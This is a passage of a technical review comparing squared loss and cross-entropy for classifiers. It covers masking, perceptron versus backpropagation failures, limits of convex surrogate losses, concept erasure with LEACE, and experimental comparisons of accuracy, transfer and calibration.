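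Linear scores can separate these classes. For example, −10x, 5 and 10x have boundaries at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. The softmax then gives the true class a probability of 0.993 at x = −1 and x = 1, and 0.987 at x = 0. Multiplying all three scores by ever larger constants drives the cross-entropy towards zero, as in the two-class case. But the masked solution has a lower squared loss, with an average of 0.33. Even the smaller scores −x, 1/2 and x, which have the same boundaries, average 0.92.

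Masking also occurs when the classes overlap slightly. In a simulation by Hastie and colleagues with three classes along a line, least squares had a training error of 33%, although the Bayes classifier's error rate was 2.5%. Adding a quadratic term reduced the training error to 4%. They suggest that K classes in a row may require polynomials of degree up to K − 1, and the number of terms grows quickly when there are many inputs. Zhang and Fu (2006) analyse masking mathematically in *Masking effects on linear regression in multi-class classification* and note that it is especially common when there are many classes.

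Hastie and colleagues also compared methods on recordings of 11 vowel sounds, each described by 10 numbers. Least squares misclassified 67% of the test examples, linear discriminant analysis 56%, and logistic regression 51%. Linear discriminant analysis models the classes as Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Its boundary is parallel to the least-squares boundary when there are two classes, but the methods differ when there are more, and Zhang and Fu explain why linear discriminant analysis avoids masking. Masking is a plausible reason for the poor least-squares result, though the comparison does not isolate it from other differences between the methods.

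*Linear Models for Classification* attributes a similar three-class failure to the Gaussian-noise assumption that Fleuret also criticises. That cannot be the whole explanation, because adding x² as a feature in the three-point example removes the failure while leaving the noise assumption just as wrong. The model can then represent the labels, and least squares fits them exactly with the functions (x² − x)/2, 1 − x² and (x² + x)/2, which output the correct one-hot vector at all three points.

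### Backpropagation and the perceptron

In the late 1980s, researchers argued over whether neural networks had the same weakness. They often trained networks with squared loss, using backpropagation to compute its gradient with respect to every weight. The perceptron rule, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, trains a linear classifier without using squared loss. It goes through the examples and adds a multiple of y·x to the weights whenever the classifier gets one wrong. If the data are linearly separable, it finds a separating classifier after finitely many steps, though the number can be very large when the gap between the classes is small.

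In *Gradient descent fails to separate*, Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1988) considered a network with no hidden layer, whose output is a linear function of the inputs passed through an increasing function, typically the logistic function. They gave examples of separable data for which the weights with the lowest squared loss do not separate the classes. In *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed* (1989), they presented separable datasets for which the squared loss has a unique minimum that misclassifies some of the data. Backpropagation fails on these datasets even if it finds the weights with the lowest loss, so poor local minima do not explain the failure. They also showed that networks with hidden layers can fail on separable data.

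A logistic output always lies between 0 and 1, which limits the penalty for going past the target on the correct side. If the targets are exactly 0 and 1, no output can go past its target, and scaling up a separating weight vector drives the squared loss to zero. On separable data, a classifier that makes mistakes can therefore have the lowest loss only if the targets lie inside the range, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

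With those targets, overshooting adds at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the loss, while a misclassified point adds at least (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. One distant point can no longer cause a mistake, but many can. Suppose the four-point example has 100 points at x = 10 instead of one. The lowest total loss is then about 0.36, with a line that misclassifies x = 1. Lines that classify every point correctly have a total loss of at least about 0.39.

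Sontag and Sussmann proposed a small change to squared loss that gives zero loss to any output beyond its target and keeps the usual squared difference for outputs that fall short. Sontag (1989), in *BP, local minima, perceptrons*, a post to an online discussion group, gave 0.75 and 0.25 as example targets, so if the label is 1, any output above 0.75 has zero loss. Sontag and Sussmann (1991), in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*, proved that when the data are separable and the network has no hidden layer, every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum. They also showed that gradient descent in continuous time, the limit of very small steps, reaches separating weights in finite time from any starting point.

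To see why there are no bad local minima, let v be a weight vector that separates the data, and suppose the current weights have a positive loss. Moving the weights slightly in the direction of v increases every example's margin. Examples short of their targets move closer to them, so their loss falls, and examples beyond their targets still have zero loss. The total loss therefore falls, so the current weights were not a local minimum. With ordinary squared loss, the same move raises the loss of examples already past their targets, and that increase can outweigh the decrease for the others.

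The guarantee requires separable data. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, constructed a dataset of 125 examples, with inputs and labels all equal to +1 or −1, for which squared loss has a local minimum that is not global. The network has four weights and a threshold, and its sigmoid output ranges from −1 to 1. The labels are the limits of this range, so no output can overshoot them. The difficulty comes from the sigmoid, which makes the loss non-convex, and from data that no linear classifier can separate. Sontag and Sussmann acknowledged that real problems might not have these pathologies, but thought it important, if so, to find out which features of real problems prevent them.

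### Repairing least squares

For a linear model without a sigmoid, the corresponding fix is the loss max(0, 1 − m)², which Zhang considers. On separable data this loss has a minimum of zero, which a linear function reaches only if every margin is at least 1.

*Linear Discriminant Functions* describes an older method, the Ho–Kashyap procedure, which keeps ordinary least squares but changes the targets. After each fit, it raises the target of every example whose margin exceeds its target, then refits. It never lowers a target. With a step size between 0 and 1, the procedure finds a separating classifier in finitely many steps if one exists. If it stops with some margins below their targets and none above, the data are not separable.

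In the four-point example, only the point at x = 10 is past its target after the first fit. The procedure raises that point's target from 1, and the fitted line classifies all four points correctly once the target exceeds 4.85. With a step size of 0.5, this takes 34 updates. When the targets start at 1 and can only increase, the procedure effectively minimises max(0, 1 − m)². Margins above 1 add no loss because the best target for an example is the larger of 1 and its margin.

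A third remedy is to leave both the loss and the targets alone and make the model more flexible. With x² as an extra feature, least squares on the four points gives

f(x) = −1 + 2.2x − 0.2x².

This function equals −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1 and x = 10, so the squared loss is zero and every point is classified correctly. The model has three coefficients and the data have three distinct inputs, so it could fit any labels at those inputs. Overparameterised models can do the same with much larger datasets, and when they fit every label exactly, no training example adds to the loss by overshooting its label.

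A curve that fits the training data exactly can still predict badly elsewhere. The fitted curve is positive only between about x = 0.48 and x = 10.52. At x = 11, just beyond the farthest positive example, its output is −1.

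## Why no convex loss guarantees the lowest error when the model is restricted

On linearly separable data, minimising cross-entropy leads a linear model to classify every point correctly, while minimising squared loss may not. That advantage disappears when no linear classifier can separate the data. Scaling up the weights then no longer drives the cross-entropy to zero, because the loss on misclassified points grows with the weights. The minimiser depends on how much loss each point contributes, and a few points can outweigh all the others, as they can with squared loss.

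### A few distant points against many near ones

Ben-David and colleagues prove this with points on a line. In one version of their example, 5% of the points are at x = −1 with label +1, and 5% are at x = 1 with label −1. The other 90% are 0.01 from zero, with labels that match the sign of x. Predicting the sign of x gives an error rate of 10%, and no linear classifier does better.

The inputs and the labels both average zero, so the least-squares intercept is zero and the slope is E[xy]/E[x²], where E is the average over the data. The near points contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to E[xy] and the distant ones contribute −0.1, so E[xy] is −0.091. Dividing by E[x²] = 0.10009 gives a slope of −0.91. The best cross-entropy slope is −3.04.

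| x | Label | Share of points | Least-squares output | Cross-entropy output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 0.91 | 3.04 |
| −0.01 | −1 | 45% | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 0.01 | +1 | 45% | −0.009 | −0.030 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | −0.91 | −3.04 |

Both lines classify the distant 10% correctly and everything else wrongly, so their error rate is 90%. Moving the threshold can lower this, but only to 45% when the slope is negative.

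The same thing happens with every convex loss that is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, which is the condition for a convex loss to be classification-calibrated. Let φ(m) be the loss at margin m, and L(w, b) the average loss of the line wx + b. Changing the sign of every x and every label leaves this dataset unchanged but turns each margin y(wx + b) into y(wx − b), so L(w, b) = L(w, −b). Since L is convex, L(w, 0) is no higher than L(w, b), so an intercept of zero is optimal.

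The derivative of L(w, 0) at w = 0 determines the sign of the minimising w. It equals φ′(0) × E[xy], which is positive because both factors are negative. Since L(w, 0) is convex and rising at w = 0, it is higher at every positive w than at w = 0, and it is lower at some negative w. The minimiser therefore has a negative slope and misclassifies all the near points.

The argument also works for distances other than 0.01. If a share ν of the points is at distance 1, the fitted slope is negative whenever the near points are closer than ν/(1 − ν), or about 0.11 for ν = 10%. With 0.1% of the points at distance 1 and the rest at 0.0005, the minimiser gets 99.9% of the data wrong, although another line gets only 0.1% wrong. Ben-David and colleagues can therefore state in their Proposition 1 that the minimiser of a convex loss can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%, however small the best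 achievable error is, as long as it is not zero.

### Two classes with the same mean

A linear fit can also fail by giving both classes the same output. Suppose the classes have equally many points. Class +1 is always at x = 0, while 90% of class −1 is at x = −1 and 10% is at x = 9. Predicting −1 below x = −0.5 and +1 above it classifies 95% of points correctly. But both classes have a mean of zero, so the best linear fit under either squared loss or cross-entropy is the constant 0. Every point then has the same output, so no change of threshold can separate the classes.

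Replacing each point's output with the average output of its class never raises the average of a convex loss (Jensen's inequality). If the class means are equal, a linear function has the same average output in both classes, so its loss cannot be lower than that of the constant function with that output. Squared loss and cross-entropy are strictly convex, so any nonzero slope gives a higher loss than the constant. With hinge loss, some sloping lines have the same loss as the constant. One of them, 0.1x + 0.05, classifies 95% of cases correctly, but minimizing the loss does not favor it over the constant.

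Exactly equal means are unlikely in practice, but nearly equal ones make the fit unstable. If the distant points are at 8.5 instead of 9, the least-squares slope is slightly positive and the error rate is 5%. If they are at 9.5, the slope is slightly negative and the error rate is 45%.

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues use the equal-means condition to remove a concept, such as a person's gender, from the vectors that a neural network computes internally. They prove that no linear predictor can beat the best constant under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean vector. If no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy, that is enough to show that the means are equal. The same holds for squared loss, because the slope that minimizes it is zero exactly when the inputs and labels are uncorrelated. Therefore, the datasets on which no linear predictor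 beats the best constant are the same for both losses.

Their method, also called LEACE, makes the class means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. They tested it on short biographies that the language model BERT had converted into vectors. After the change, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

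The LEACE theorem covers only convex losses, and the 0-1 loss is not convex, so the abstract overstates the result when it says that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". In the example above, the class means are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing, yet a linear classifier with a threshold at −0.5 identifies the class 95% of the time. Testing with logistic regression cannot rule out such a classifier, because logistic regression minimises one of the losses that the theorem covers.

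*LEACE* also proves that equal means give every linear predictor the same average output in each class, a property it calls statistical parity. But the predictor's decisions can still differ between the classes. With the threshold at −0.5, the classifier predicts +1 for all of class +1 and for only 10% of class −1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar limit for AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. A score with no information about the class has an AUROC of 0.5, but here x has an AUROC of 0.9.

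### What a margin guarantees

Guarantees become possible if most points are on the correct side of some linear boundary and far from it. Ben-David and colleagues assume that all inputs have length at most 1, and that some linear classifier with a weight vector of length at most B gives a margin of at least 1 to all but a share ν of the points. The points that meet this margin are at least 1/B from the boundary, so a larger B allows a narrower gap. The remaining points are on the wrong side or too close.

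Under this assumption, the minimiser of hinge loss has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. The proof assumes that the good classifier's outputs lie between −B and B, which is true when its intercept is zero. The good classifier's hinge loss is then zero on points with a margin of at least 1 and at most B + 1 on the others, so its average is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's average hinge loss is no higher, and hinge loss is never below 0-1 loss, so the same bound applies to its error rate. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1%, the error rate is at most 1.1%. In the example with points at distance 0.01, B is 100 and ν is 10%, so the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

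Ben-David and colleagues show that for any convex loss, there is a dataset on which the minimiser has an error rate of at least ν(B + 1)/2, or 50% if that is smaller. The guarantee for hinge loss is therefore within a factor of 2 of the best possible for any convex loss.

Their construction uses three groups of points. For instance, let 1% of the points be at x = −1 with label +1, 5% at x = −0.1 with label −1, and 94% at x = 0.1 with label +1. A threshold at zero misclassifies only the 1% at x = −1. But the line 10x, which has that threshold, has an average hinge loss of 0.11, while the constant 1 has 0.10. The constant minimises the hinge loss, and it misclassifies 5% of the points. Least squares and cross-entropy both have an error rate of 6%, because they misclassify the groups at x = −0.1 and x = −1.

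The worst case grows with B² instead of B for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. A point at distance 1 on the wrong side can have an output of −B, which gives a hinge loss of B + 1 but a squared loss of (B + 1)². For squared loss, Ben-David and colleagues give a lower bound on the worst-case error rate of ν(B − 1)²/128, capped at 1/8. The corresponding bound for the exponential loss grows exponentially with B.

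These are only lower bounds, and their constants are small. The quadratic bound exceeds the hinge guarantee of (B + 1)ν only when B is above about 131. But when ν is small, squared loss can lead to a much higher error than the quadratic bound. For example, the four separable points from the previous section have B = 20 and ν = 0 when scaled to fit within length 1, and least squares still misclassifies a quarter of them.

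For cross-entropy too, Ben-David and colleagues give only a lower bound, which grows roughly in proportion to νB. They conclude that cross-entropy behaves much like hinge loss when B is large, but a lower bound cannot show that by itself. An upper bound follows from a variation of the hinge argument. Multiply the good classifier by a constant c. Its cross-entropy is then at most e^(−c) on the points with a margin of at least 1, and at most cB + log 2 on the others. Choosing c = log(1/(νB)), for νB below 1, and dividing by log 2 gives

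error rate ≤ ν + νB(1 + log(1/(νB)))/log 2.

With B = 20 and ν = 0.01%, this is 2.1%, compared with 0.21% for hinge loss. Squared loss can have an error rate of at least 25% under the same conditions. So cross-entropy is also subject to the failure described in Proposition 1, but it has an advantage over squared loss when the data are nearly separable with a clear gap.

All these bounds assume that training minimises the expected loss exactly. Training on n examples adds an estimation error. Ben-David and colleagues argue that in high dimensions this error is of order B²/n for both hinge loss and squared loss, so hinge loss is still better in the worst case. They acknowledge that squared loss might have a much smaller estimation error in low dimensions.

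### Randomly flipped labels

In the examples so far, the troublesome labels were in carefully chosen places, but random label errors can be just as harmful. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate their 2010 theorem. It covers convex losses that have a continuous derivative, never increase with the margin, have a negative slope at zero and approach zero for large margins. Cross-entropy and the exponential loss meet these conditions. Hinge loss doesn't because it has a kink, and squared loss doesn't because it rises again as the margin grows.

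The theorem is that for any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset of three distinct points that a linear classifier can separate with a positive margin, but on which the loss fails under noise. Flipping each label with that probability makes the minimiser of the loss misclassify half of the original data. The dataset can depend on the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem does not imply that a little noise causes this failure on every dataset.

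*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) lists the points explicitly. In one instance, a quarter of the data is at (1, 0), half is at (0.05, −0.05) and a quarter is at (0.05, 0.25), all with label +1. The model has no intercept. (Adding each point's mirror image with label −1 would give the same weights and make the best intercept zero.) The first coordinate alone classifies every point correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped, the weights that minimise cross-entropy are about (2.92, 3.54). The output at (0.05, −0.05) is then −0.03, so the model misclassifies that half of the data. Without the flipped labels, minimising cross-entropy would classify every point correctly.

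Squared loss can tolerate this kind of noise. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) prove that flipping labels at a uniform rate r multiplies the least-squares weights by 1 − 2r. If r is below 50%, every output keeps its sign, so the predictions do not change. The result does not hold if the noise rate varies between inputs, because the factor then differs from point to point.

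But predictions that stay the same under noise can still be wrong. On the same three points, the least-squares weights are about (1.13, 2.10) with clean labels and (0.90, 1.68) with 10% of labels flipped. Both misclassify the point at (0.05, −0.05), so the error rate is 50% with or without noise. Long and Servedio make the same criticism of the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, which other researchers had proposed for its robustness to noise. When the length of the weight vector is limited, the minimiser of this loss is the same with and without flipped labels, but it can misclassify half of a clean, separable dataset.

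### Do richer models escape?

Mansour and colleagues argue that the failure in Long and Servedio's theorem comes from the linear model rather than the convex loss. With 10% of the labels flipped, the probability of a positive label is 0.9 at all three points. A model whose output can be set separately at each point would minimise cross-entropy by outputting the log-odds, log 9 ≈ 2.2, at all three, and would classify them all correctly. Mansour and colleagues prove that a boosting algorithm that minimises the same kinds of loss learns the best predictor on these data, whatever the noise rate, if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of linear ones.

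The same remedy works for the first example in this section. With x³ as an extra feature, the function 100.01x − 101.01x³ gives the correct label at all four inputs, so its squared loss is zero. A model that also includes x² can separate the classes that have equal means.

Ben-David and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that results based on classification calibration usually let the model class grow with the sample until it can approximate any function, so these results mostly describe what happens with unlimited data. Switching to a deep network also makes the training problem nonconvex. Still, their own bounds concern the worst dataset for each value of B and ν, and a richer model can do far better on a particular dataset.

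Linear models also often do better than the worst case. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss gives reasonable accuracy on natural data, although it fails on their example. The constructions all either set a few distant points against many near ones or give one class a long tail that cancels the difference in means. They show that a loss cannot guarantee the lowest error, but not how often a linear model trained on real data will fail.

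### Guarantees for a given model class

More recent work looks for guarantees that take the model class into account. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, explain that the standard theory bounds how far a classifier's error is above the Bayes error, but gives no neat bound on how far it is above the best error in the model class when the Bayes classifier is outside that class.

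*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) addresses this with H-consistency bounds, where H is the model class. Such a bound limits how far a classifier's error can exceed the lowest error in H, based on how far its surrogate loss exceeds the lowest loss in H. Proposition 1 seems to rule out such a bound, because the least-squares line has the lowest squared loss of any line, yet its error rate is 80 percentage points above that of the best line.

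The bounds still hold if they include another quantity, the minimisability gap. This is the lowest average loss that any single function in H achieves, minus the average loss when the best function in H is chosen separately for each input. In the example from Proposition 1, the best line has an average squared loss of 0.917. At any single input, some line gives exactly the right label, so the second average is zero and the gap is 0.917. For the 0-1 loss, the gap is 0.1.

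Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives explicit bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. For linear models whose intercept can be as large as 1, the bound for max(0, 1 − m)² is

excess error ≤ √(excess loss + gap) − gap for the 0-1 loss.

All the margins of the least-squares line in the example are below 1, so the line also minimises this loss, and its average loss is the same. The bound is therefore √0.917 − 0.1 ≈ 0.86, and the actual excess error is 0.8.

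In this case, the bound adds nothing to the square-root bound for unrestricted functions. A linear function with an intercept can produce the ideal output at any single input, so the excess loss and the gap add up to the excess loss over all possible functions. H-consistency bounds differ from older bounds when the model class also limits the output at a single input, for example because the intercept must be small.

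Calibration does not guarantee the lowest error when the model class is restricted, and even specialists have overlooked this. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) stated that calibration always implies consistency, meaning that minimizing the surrogate loss within the class also minimizes the error there. They withdrew the statement in a corrigendum after other researchers found a counterexample.

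Zhong shows that the bounds for smooth losses, including squared loss and cross-entropy, all have the same square-root shape near zero. When the model class is restricted, these losses therefore differ mainly in the size of their gaps. But the gap depends on the unknown distribution of the data, and Zhong describes it as something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". So a practitioner who has chosen a linear model cannot use these bounds to predict whether squared loss or cross-entropy will lead to fewer mistakes.

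## Experiments comparing squared loss with cross-entropy

Worst-case bounds do not settle which loss makes fewer mistakes on ordinary data, so researchers have compared them by experiment. The early large comparisons were between squared loss and hinge loss, because support vector machines were then the standard classifiers. Hui and Belkin recount that the evidence was mixed, although the common intuition favoured hinge loss. In his 2002 doctoral thesis, Ryan Rifkin compared the two losses on a wide range of problems, found them essentially equal, and concluded that the choice should depend on which was easier to compute. Que and Belkin (2016) found that squared loss outperformed hinge loss on most of their tasks.

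Early comparisons of the two losses were smaller and had conflicting results. Kline and Berardi (2005) argued for cross-entropy after testing networks with at most five nodes per layer. Golik and colleagues (2013) found that squared loss did better on speech and handwriting recognition if the networks started from good pretrained weights.

### A comparison across language, speech and vision

Hui and Belkin tested much larger networks on 14 datasets, with between about 2,100 and 90 million training examples. The language tasks included deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), tagging programming questions by topic (text-c20), and predicting the characters of Wikipedia text (text8 and enwik8). They used BERT, a pretrained language model, Transformer-XL and two kinds of recurrent network for these tasks. For speech, they used recurrent networks and transformers on the TIMIT,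 Wall Street Journal and Librispeech datasets. For vision, they trained convolutional networks and a transformer on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Hui and Belkin trained each network five times with each loss, starting from different random weights. For cross-entropy, they used published settings that other researchers had chosen for that loss. They changed only the learning rate among these settings for squared loss, but they also removed the softmax and, on most tasks with 42 or more classes, rescaled the loss.

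Hui and Belkin stopped training with cross-entropy once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs (passes through the data). For squared loss, they tried both this rule and a limit equal to the number of epochs cross-entropy had needed, so that both losses used the same amount of computation.

| Dataset and measure | Network | Squared loss | Squared loss, equal epochs | Cross-entropy | Spread |
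| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRPC, accuracy | BERT | 83.8 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 0.77 |
| MRPC, accuracy | LSTM+CNN | 73.2 | 72.5 | 69.4 | 0.38 |
| enwik8, accuracy | Transformer-XL | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 0.23 |
| Librispeech, word error | VGG+BLSTM | 9.8 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, accuracy | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 0.05 |
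| ImageNet, accuracy | EfficientNet | 74.6 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 0.14 |

All figures are percentages or percentage points, and lower word error is better. The spread is the larger of the two losses' standard deviations across the five runs.

Hui and Belkin count 28 tasks and report that squared loss was better or equal on 22. Their tables contain 27 main comparisons, not counting second measures such as top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (whether the true class is among the five highest outputs). Squared loss is ahead in 17, level in 5 and behind in 5, so the figure of 22 is right but includes five ties. It also includes two of the speech networks twice, once for errors in words and once for errors in characters.

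Squared loss was ahead in 9 of the 14 language comparisons and 6 of the 8 in speech, but only 2 of the 5 in vision. When both losses were given the same number of epochs, squared loss was ahead in 15 of the 27 comparisons, level in 5 and behind in 7. Its lead on Librispeech shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3, because the best squared-loss run had used 30 epochs and the cross-entropy run 20.

### How large the differences are

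Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs of the same network. Of the 22 comparisons that are not ties, 12 have a gap larger than this variation, and squared loss does better in 10 of those. But two of the 10 gaps exceed the variation by less than 0.03 points, and two more are gaps of 0.1 points in image classification, which could be mostly rounding.

That leaves six clear wins for squared loss: two on MRPC, one each on text-c20 and text8, and two with the same Librispeech network. Cross-entropy clearly wins on enwik8 and with EfficientNet. Hui and Belkin also report that results varied less between runs with squared loss on 21 of 28 tasks. In their table, squared loss has the smaller standard deviation in 19 of 29 rows. These standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from five runs.

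Training accuracies help to explain the largest gaps. Squared loss had its largest advantage, 3.8 points, with the LSTM+CNN network on MRPC. That network reached 98.3% training accuracy with squared loss but only 92.5% with cross-entropy, which was trained at half the learning rate. A higher rate or longer training might have let cross-entropy catch up. With EfficientNet, where cross-entropy did better by 2.4 points, training accuracy was 81.4% with cross-entropy and 75.1% with squared loss. In both cases, the network that did worse had also fitted its training data less well, so neither gap is strong evidence about which loss generalises better.

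The Librispeech result is harder to explain this way. The squared-loss network had a higher word error on the training recordings, 0.8% against 0.4%, but a lower word error on the test recordings. BERT also fitted MRPC almost perfectly with either loss. However, its learning rate was 2.5 times as high with squared loss. The test set also has only about 1,700 sentence pairs, so a gap of 1.7 points amounts to 29 pairs.

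Hui and Belkin suggest that squared loss could do even better with architectures and settings chosen for it. This is plausible, but they had already adjusted the learning rate for squared loss while keeping the published one for cross-entropy. The comparison therefore favours cross-entropy in most respects, but the choice of learning rate, which can matter a great deal, favours squared loss.

They are also cautious about the apparent difference between fields, since EfficientNet is the only vision network with a large gap. For the recurrent speech networks, squared loss had its largest relative advantage on the largest dataset, Librispeech. But a transformer trained on the same recordings had a slightly lower word error rate with cross-entropy (9.2%) than with squared loss (9.4%).

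### Tuned losses, fixed features and a combined loss

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared tuned losses on ImageNet more fairly. They used 50,046 images held out from the training set to choose the settings and stopping time for each loss, then trained eight ResNet-50 networks per loss. Squared loss, in the rescaled form that Hui and Belkin used, reached 77.2% top-1 accuracy and softmax cross-entropy reached 77.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Squared loss had lower top-5 accuracy, at 92.8% against 93.4%.

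The study also tested seven variants of cross-entropy, such as adding dropout or penalising large outputs. All seven were significantly more accurate than plain cross-entropy, and the best reached 77.9%. So although squared loss matches plain cross-entropy on this task, a practitioner willing to change the loss could get higher accuracy from these variants.

In these experiments, the whole network can adapt to the loss. Only the final stage could change in a comparison using *MEG2text*, a system that decodes words from magnetic recordings of brain activity, because its developers trained the classifiers on identical frozen features. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) reports that cross-entropy scored 2.77 points higher than squared loss on the test data, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 4.43.

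The main score in that experiment gives credit for having the true word among the leading candidates. Squared loss also reduced top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first choice. Compared with picking the word whose representation was most similar, squared loss lowered top-1 accuracy by 4.23 points and cross-entropy by only 0.21. This may be because the model class was restricted, so the classifier could not reshape the features to suit squared loss, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

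The two losses can also be added together. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, proposed the sum of the cross-entropy and the average squared output over the incorrect classes. In the earlier notation, with C classes and true class y, this is

squentropy = −f_y + log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_C)) + (1/(C − 1)) × (sum of f_k² over all k ≠ y).

The squared term in squentropy pulls the outputs of the wrong classes towards zero but does not limit the output of the true class. For three classes with the second one true, the outputs (0, 5, 0) have a squared loss of 16 but a squentropy of only 0.01. Squentropy therefore does not penalize an overshoot on the true class, which causes much of the trouble with squared loss in linear models. Unlike cross-entropy, it penalizes pushing a wrong class's output far below zero.

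Hui and colleagues report that models trained with squentropy were more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy or rescaled squared loss, gave better-calibrated probabilities, and varied less between random initialisations. Squentropy has no parameters of its own to tune and often works with the learning rate already chosen for cross-entropy, which removes one difficulty in interpreting the earlier comparison.

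### Transfer to other datasets

Networks with the same accuracy can still differ in what their hidden layers represent. Researchers often reuse an ImageNet network by discarding its last layer and training a new classifier on the features from the layer before it. Kornblith and colleagues did this for eight other image datasets, training a logistic regression on the features and leaving the remaining layers unchanged.

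| Dataset | Features trained with squared loss | Features trained with cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 84.7 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.3 | 76.9 |
| Food | 39.8 | 74.6 |
| Bird species | 21.8 | 55.4 |
| Car models | 15.3 | 60.3 |

Average accuracy over the eight datasets was about 48% with features from squared loss and 76% with features from cross-entropy, even though the two kinds of network were equally accurate on ImageNet. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images, showed the same pattern.

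The variants of cross-entropy that improved ImageNet accuracy also tended to give less transferable features, though the effect was most extreme for squared loss. One cross-entropy variant reduced accuracy on car models from 60.3% to 36.7%. Kornblith and colleagues attribute this tendency to how tightly the losses make the network cluster the images of each class. Tight clusters help to separate the original classes, but they discard differences within a class that a new task may need, such as those between one sports car and another.

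The disadvantage almost disappears if the whole network is retrained on the new task. After retraining, average accuracy was 85.6% for networks first trained with squared loss and 86.2% for those first trained with cross-entropy. A comparison of the hidden layers suggests this is because the choice of loss mainly changed the last few layers, which retraining can repair.

### Unfamiliar data

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, also found a disadvantage for squared loss outside the training data. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network's features to shrink towards a single point for each class. Harun and colleagues designed a network that encourages collapse in its last layers and prevents it in earlier ones, and trained it on 100 ImageNet classes. As one of several checks on the design, they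 replaced cross-entropy with squared loss.

Harun and colleagues measured two kinds of error on eight other datasets. The first was the rate at which the network accepted unfamiliar images as familiar, with the threshold set so that it recognised 95% of the familiar ones. This rate was 6.74 percentage points lower with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The second was the error of a new classifier trained on the network's frozen features to recognise the new classes, which was 17.71 points lower with cross-entropy. They call this generalisation to unfamiliar data, but it is a test of transfer, much like the one by Kornblith and colleagues, and the results agree.

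The detection result is weaker evidence against squared loss in general. Harun and colleagues used the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the outputs to decide whether an image was familiar. That quantity is part of the formula for softmax cross-entropy, so it may suit networks trained with that loss. They also built the rest of their method around cross-entropy. A detection score designed for squared-loss outputs might narrow the gap.

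### Calibration

Accuracy also does not measure whether a classifier's confidence is justified. Hui and Belkin did not measure calibration, but in image experiments by Hu, Wang and colleagues, networks trained with squared loss were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained two networks to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. One minimised cross-entropy, and the other minimised the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Both started from the same pretrained model with 7 billion parameters.

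On questions like those used in training, the average calibration gap was 0.07 with cross-entropy and 0.09 with squared loss. On six other datasets, it was 0.24 with cross-entropy and 0.33 with squared loss. Training on the squared difference did not give a lower squared difference at test time than training with cross-entropy. It was 0.22 for both networks on questions like those used in training, and on the other datasets it was 0.27 with cross-entropy and 0.32 with squared loss.

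These results show that squared loss does not always give better-calibrated networks. They are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because the tasks differ and Damani and colleagues applied squared loss to a probability instead of a raw output.

### Squared loss on probabilities

Language models also learn by classification: at each step, the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. The character-prediction tasks of Hui and Belkin are a small version of this, with 27 classes for text8 and 204 for enwik8, and each loss won one of them. Recent work on language models mostly uses a different squared loss, the Brier score, which compares the label with the probabilities after the softmax. If p_k is the probability of class k and z_k the corresponding entry of the one-hot label, the loss is

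(p₁ − z₁)² + … + (p_C − z_C)² = 1 − 2p_y + (p₁² + … + p_C²).

Some papers report 1 minus this quantity, so that a higher score is better. Hui and Belkin treat the Brier score as another name for squared loss in classification, but their networks had no softmax, and the two can rank the same predictions in opposite orders. Suppose again that the second of three classes is the true one:

| Raw outputs | Squared loss on raw outputs | Squared loss on probabilities | Cross-entropy |
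| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 16 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

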